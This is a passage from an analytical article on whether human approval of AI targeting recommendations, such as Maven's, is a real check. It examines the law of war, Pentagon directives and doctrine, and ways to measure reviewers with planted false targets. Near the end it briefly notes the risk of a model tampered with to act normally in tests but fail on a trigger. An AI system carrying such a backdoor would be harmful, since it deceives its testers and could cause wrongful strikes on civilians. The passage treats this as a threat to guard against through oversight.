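"Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The captain of Vincennes had only a few minutes to identify the aircraft, while a headquarters planning to bomb a building tomorrow can order a new image today. The duty is less clear when a headquarters is short of time because its commander wants to hit 1,000 targets in a day. If feasibility depended only on the time left for each target, a commander could weaken the duty by ordering more strikes. It seems better to ask how much checking a slower campaign would have allowed and what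 harm the delay would have caused, but the article does not settle this.

The duty to choose methods that spare civilians is also relevant to Talbert's argument about hidden options. A reviewer who sees only a proposed strike on a house, and not the option of waiting until the rocket crew has left, cannot choose the method that spares civilians. A commander who knows that the software omits such options would have a legal as well as a moral reason to ask for them.

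Under Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a school or a house is in military use must presume that it is not. The article gives no figure for how much doubt is enough, so a commander cannot use it to decide whether an accurate score of 80% justifies a strike or whether 95% is needed.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for approving new weapons and a working group to the 2012 directive, but no major new limits.

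The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if its own software points out possible targets. The dispute is about software that is not part of any particular weapon, such as a headquarters program that ranks buildings as targets for an air campaign.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive does not cover decision-support software. On their reading, a cruise missile needs a review but the program that recommended its target does not, because an officer must act on the recommendation before the missile is fired. They think this exemption rests on the mistaken assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it does not itself use force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets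 as a weapon system in its own right.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower rule, because officers also use maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts to choose targets, and a full weapons review for each would be absurd. A workable rule might cover only software that nominates or ranks things to attack, such as Maven.

Extending the directive would bring decision aids under review, but it might not change much for the people who use them. "Appropriate levels" could mean studying a house for an hour or glancing at an incoming missile. This flexibility is useful because the two decisions differ, but it also lets an armed force call almost any amount of review appropriate. The Pentagon would have to specify what is appropriate for each kind of decision before anyone could check whether a unit had complied.

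Some critics of the directive fear that even this standard is disappearing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But a Bloomberg News story carried by The Straits Times in June still described the requirement as current policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the congressional armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit weapons from killing people without real human control. If so, the main safeguard is a policy that the Pentagon can change.

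In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. There was no sign of a published update by 4 December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it.

The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also holds commanders accountable for civil liberties and privacy. Its public text does not set a standard for how a person should review a target. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Senators introduced at least two bills on military AI in the same month, the *Human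 Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* and Kirsten Gillibrand's bill *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence*.

### AI that starts actions under human monitoring

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to The Straits Times, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

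The quoted passages do not specify which actions the AI would start. Software that sends a drone to take another picture could improve a reviewer's evidence, and a mistake would usually waste only some flying time. Software that starts an attack puts the human on the loop, as a monitor. Skitka's students did badly at noticing events that their aid had not announced, and the monitor would face a similar task. Letting software start planned strikes would also, in effect, approve by default any that reviewers had no time to check.

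The doctrine also warns the military against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix states that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official, asked about the revision, told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing present practice and the new chapter is about the future, so the statement does not contradict the doctrine. But people could disagree about which decisions are "critical". Choosing which of 5,000 possible targets an officer sees may not count as a critical decision, even though it determines which targets the officer can approve.

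### International and British texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says endorsing states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. It covers military AI generally, including decision aids that an agreement on autonomous weapons might miss.

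Talks on such an agreement take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Government experts have agreed on elements of a possible instrument but have not decided whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft as combining prohibitions with regulations and emphasising the role of people in using force. On 21 November, a review conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

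Even a strong treaty might not cover most AI decision aids, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, and an aid that waits for an officer to click is not an autonomous weapon. Separate informal exchanges at the UN in June dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

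In 2025 the British government promised more than £1 billion to support a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording leaves much the same question about decision aids as the US directive does. But the British policy also has ethical principles for all defence AI, one of which is that the relevant people must understand a system's outputs. That gives a reviewer better grounds for demanding the evidence behind a recommendation, although the policy does not guarantee the time needed to understand it.

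### Four conditions for a real check

Approval is likely to catch mistakes only if reviewers have enough time, evidence independent of the machine, relevant skill, and the authority to refuse without penalty. Both the rules and the evidence cover some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Closest rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Article 57, where more checking is feasible | Laboratory experiments with deadlines |
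| Evidence independent of the machine | Article 57's duty to verify, by implication | Accident investigations and laboratory experiments |
| Skill | The Political Declaration's clause on training | Studies of experts, accident investigations and experiments with professionals |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Article 57's duty to call off an attack on a target that proves not to be military | Mostly inference, with some experiments on incentives and accountability |

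A single minimum review time would not suit every target, because an expert may recognise a water tower in five seconds, while working out who lives in a house can take days. An armed force could test reviewers on cases of each type where the correct answer is known, vary the time allowed, and find the point at which more time stops improving their decisions. If, for example, reviewers caught 40% of wrong recommendations in one minute, 75% in four and 77% in eight, four minutes would be a sensible starting point for that type. The experiments described earlier support the general idea that hurry reduces accuracy, but they used tasks involving mazes and alien patients, so their results cannot be used to set the minimum time for reviewing a missile launcher.

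Independent evidence needs a careful definition, because two reports may share a source. Suppose that each of two sources wrongly marks 10% of harmless buildings as military. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly mark the same building in about 1% of cases. If the second source copies the first, both will mark the same 10%, and the second adds nothing. At the Minab school, checking Maven's recommendation against the database it came from would have seemed to confirm the mistaken recommendation. A recent photograph would have been an independent check, because it would not have repeated the database's error.

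Either comparison can satisfy a rule that requires "human verification". A better rule would name acceptable sources for each kind of target and require the reviewer to open at least one. Even then, both sources could be wrong for the same reason, such as an enemy decoy.

The rules on skill mostly require training. For example, the June memorandum orders a curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI. But attending a course does not show that a reviewer can spot a wrong recommendation. The Patriot crews and the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all received training. An armed force would have more reason to trust its reviewers if they had to pass a test on the software's actual mistakes, and retake it after each major update.

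Authority to refuse is the condition with the least direct evidence. Reviewers usually have this authority formally, and Article 57 requires them to call off an attack when a target turns out not to be military. But most refusals come earlier, when a reviewer only has doubts. An officer who expects a poor evaluation for refusing too often may approve a doubtful target even if no one gives an improper order.

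The experiments described earlier did not punish people for rejecting a machine's advice. The closest support comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose participants accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned more money. This suggests that incentives affect how carefully people check, but it does not show how a reviewer would react to an impatient general.

A Pentagon memo of September 2026 makes requests for anti-drone equipment harder to refuse than to approve. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a central task force. That may be sensible when the usual problem is slow paperwork, but the same rule for targets would encourage reviewers to approve whenever they were unsure.

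Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves an AI recommendation. This would help investigators and might make some reviewers more careful. But accountability would do little to help a reviewer check a recommendation in ten seconds with no independent evidence. Naming the reviewer could also shift blame away from the commander who set the pace.

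### Measuring whether review works

An armed force can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knows to be wrong. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Headquarters would record whether the reviewer rejected the false target and then reveal that it was a test.

The approval rate alone is nearly useless. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them right, and two reviewers each see all of them and reject 50. The first rejects 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones. The second rejects two wrong ones and 48 right ones, about what random choice would produce. Both have an approval rate of 95%, but the first makes 20 errors and the second makes 96. Accepting every recommendation would have produced 50 errors.

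To tell these reviewers apart, the headquarters needs the two rates used earlier, *w* for rejecting wrong advice and *r* for rejecting right advice. It can estimate *w* from the planted mistakes. To estimate *r*, it also has to include recommendations it already knows are right, such as confirmed targets from past operations. If it planted only mistakes, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

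The number of tests needed is manageable for a headquarters but large for an individual. If reviewers catch about 80% of planted mistakes, roughly 60 tests will usually estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. A headquarters that adds six planted mistakes a day to the 300 recommendations it reviews would reach 60 tests in ten days. If five people shared the work equally, estimating each person's rate with the same precision would take about 50 days. Separate estimates for each kind of target would take longer still, and an average across targets could hide that a team is good at finding launchers but bad at recognising schools.

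Time per decision is a useful warning sign. If the median time falls from four minutes to 40 seconds whenever the queue is long, somebody should check whether *w* has fallen too. But reviewers can leave a file open without working on it, and an expert can be both fast and right. A headquarters that rewarded long reviews would probably get longer reviews but not better checking.

Logs like those described earlier would connect these figures to real decisions. They should also record the software version in use, so an auditor can tell whether an update changed the results.

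Rosen and Anderson-Samways also ask that the software's written chain of reasoning be kept. This record would be useful, but an auditor would still have to test whether it describes how the software produced the recommendation.

It is doubtful whether the Pentagon has enough people for this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey cannot show how common the problem is, because the sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.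 The guidelines encourage monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo, which the audit's director contrasted with a binding instruction.

### Cost, secrecy and artificial tests

Measuring oversight would take people away from other work. Sixty tests at four minutes each use only four hours of reviewers' time, but preparing them takes longer because analysts must build realistic cases and establish the right answers. Smaller units could share a central library of cases. The effort still seems modest for a force that relies on review to prevent unlawful strikes, though it is harder to justify for software that only schedules lorries.

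The need for secrecy is a better argument against publishing the results than against collecting them. An enemy who learned that reviewers rarely question pictures of buses might disguise other vehicles as buses, or make buses look like launchers. Inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances could see the detailed figures, while the public would learn only that the tests took place and whether units met the standard. Outsiders would have to trust the inspectors. But some secrecy has little to do with protecting such details. For example, the Pentagon has still not released the targeting doctrine of April 2026, which is not classified.

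Tests could also overstate how well people reviewed targets before testing began, because a reviewer who knows that some targets are fake may look harder than usual. If the tests continue, the extra care is a benefit. A harder problem to fix is that testers can plant only mistakes they have thought of. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing and fails when it meets a particular trigger. Planted cases would not reveal this kind of fault, although they would still show whether reviewers notice wrong targets.

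Using real past errors would make tests more realistic. The tests would also have to keep false targets from reaching a weapon. Because Maven sends approved orders straight to the artillery's control system, the software would have to block a planted target after the reviewer approved it. A ship under attack should not receive false tracks, so its crew would have to take such tests in a simulator.

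### Speed and the approval button

Officials who want faster decisions argue that delay also kills people. If an enemy needs five minutes to find and shell a unit, and the unit's headquarters needs 20 to respond, careful review may come too late for the soldiers. Software that cut the response to three minutes could save them. The memorandum of June 2026 blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and the September memo on anti-drone equipment tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also aims to have a new command for autonomous warfare in initial operation by October 2027.

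The argument is strong for incoming missiles and artillery duels but much weaker for a fixed target such as a building, unless the people or weapons inside are about to leave. The claim that future wars will require complete autonomy is a forecast, and each side's attempt to be faster gives the other a reason to speed up.

Even so, careful review does not always serve an armed force's own interests. Suppose a slower process produces 100 strikes a day and five hit the wrong target, while a faster one produces 300 and 60 hit the wrong target. The faster force makes 12 times as many mistakes but also hits 240 correct targets instead of 95. A commander who counted only destroyed equipment might prefer the faster process, so civilians near the targets need a rule that also takes the 60 mistaken strikes into account.

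On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that an approval button does not prove human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that human approval may not be enough as AI takes on a larger role. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or a university, and none representing a command that uses the software.

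The witnesses were right that a reviewer who can press "approve" or "reject" but has no independent evidence may not control much. Skitka's students could reject every wrong instruction, yet they followed two-thirds of them. This does not show that American reviewers usually approve targets carelessly. The Pentagon could answer the witnesses with figures on how often reviewers catch planted mistakes when working at the pace of a campaign, but not by repeating that a human is always in the loop.
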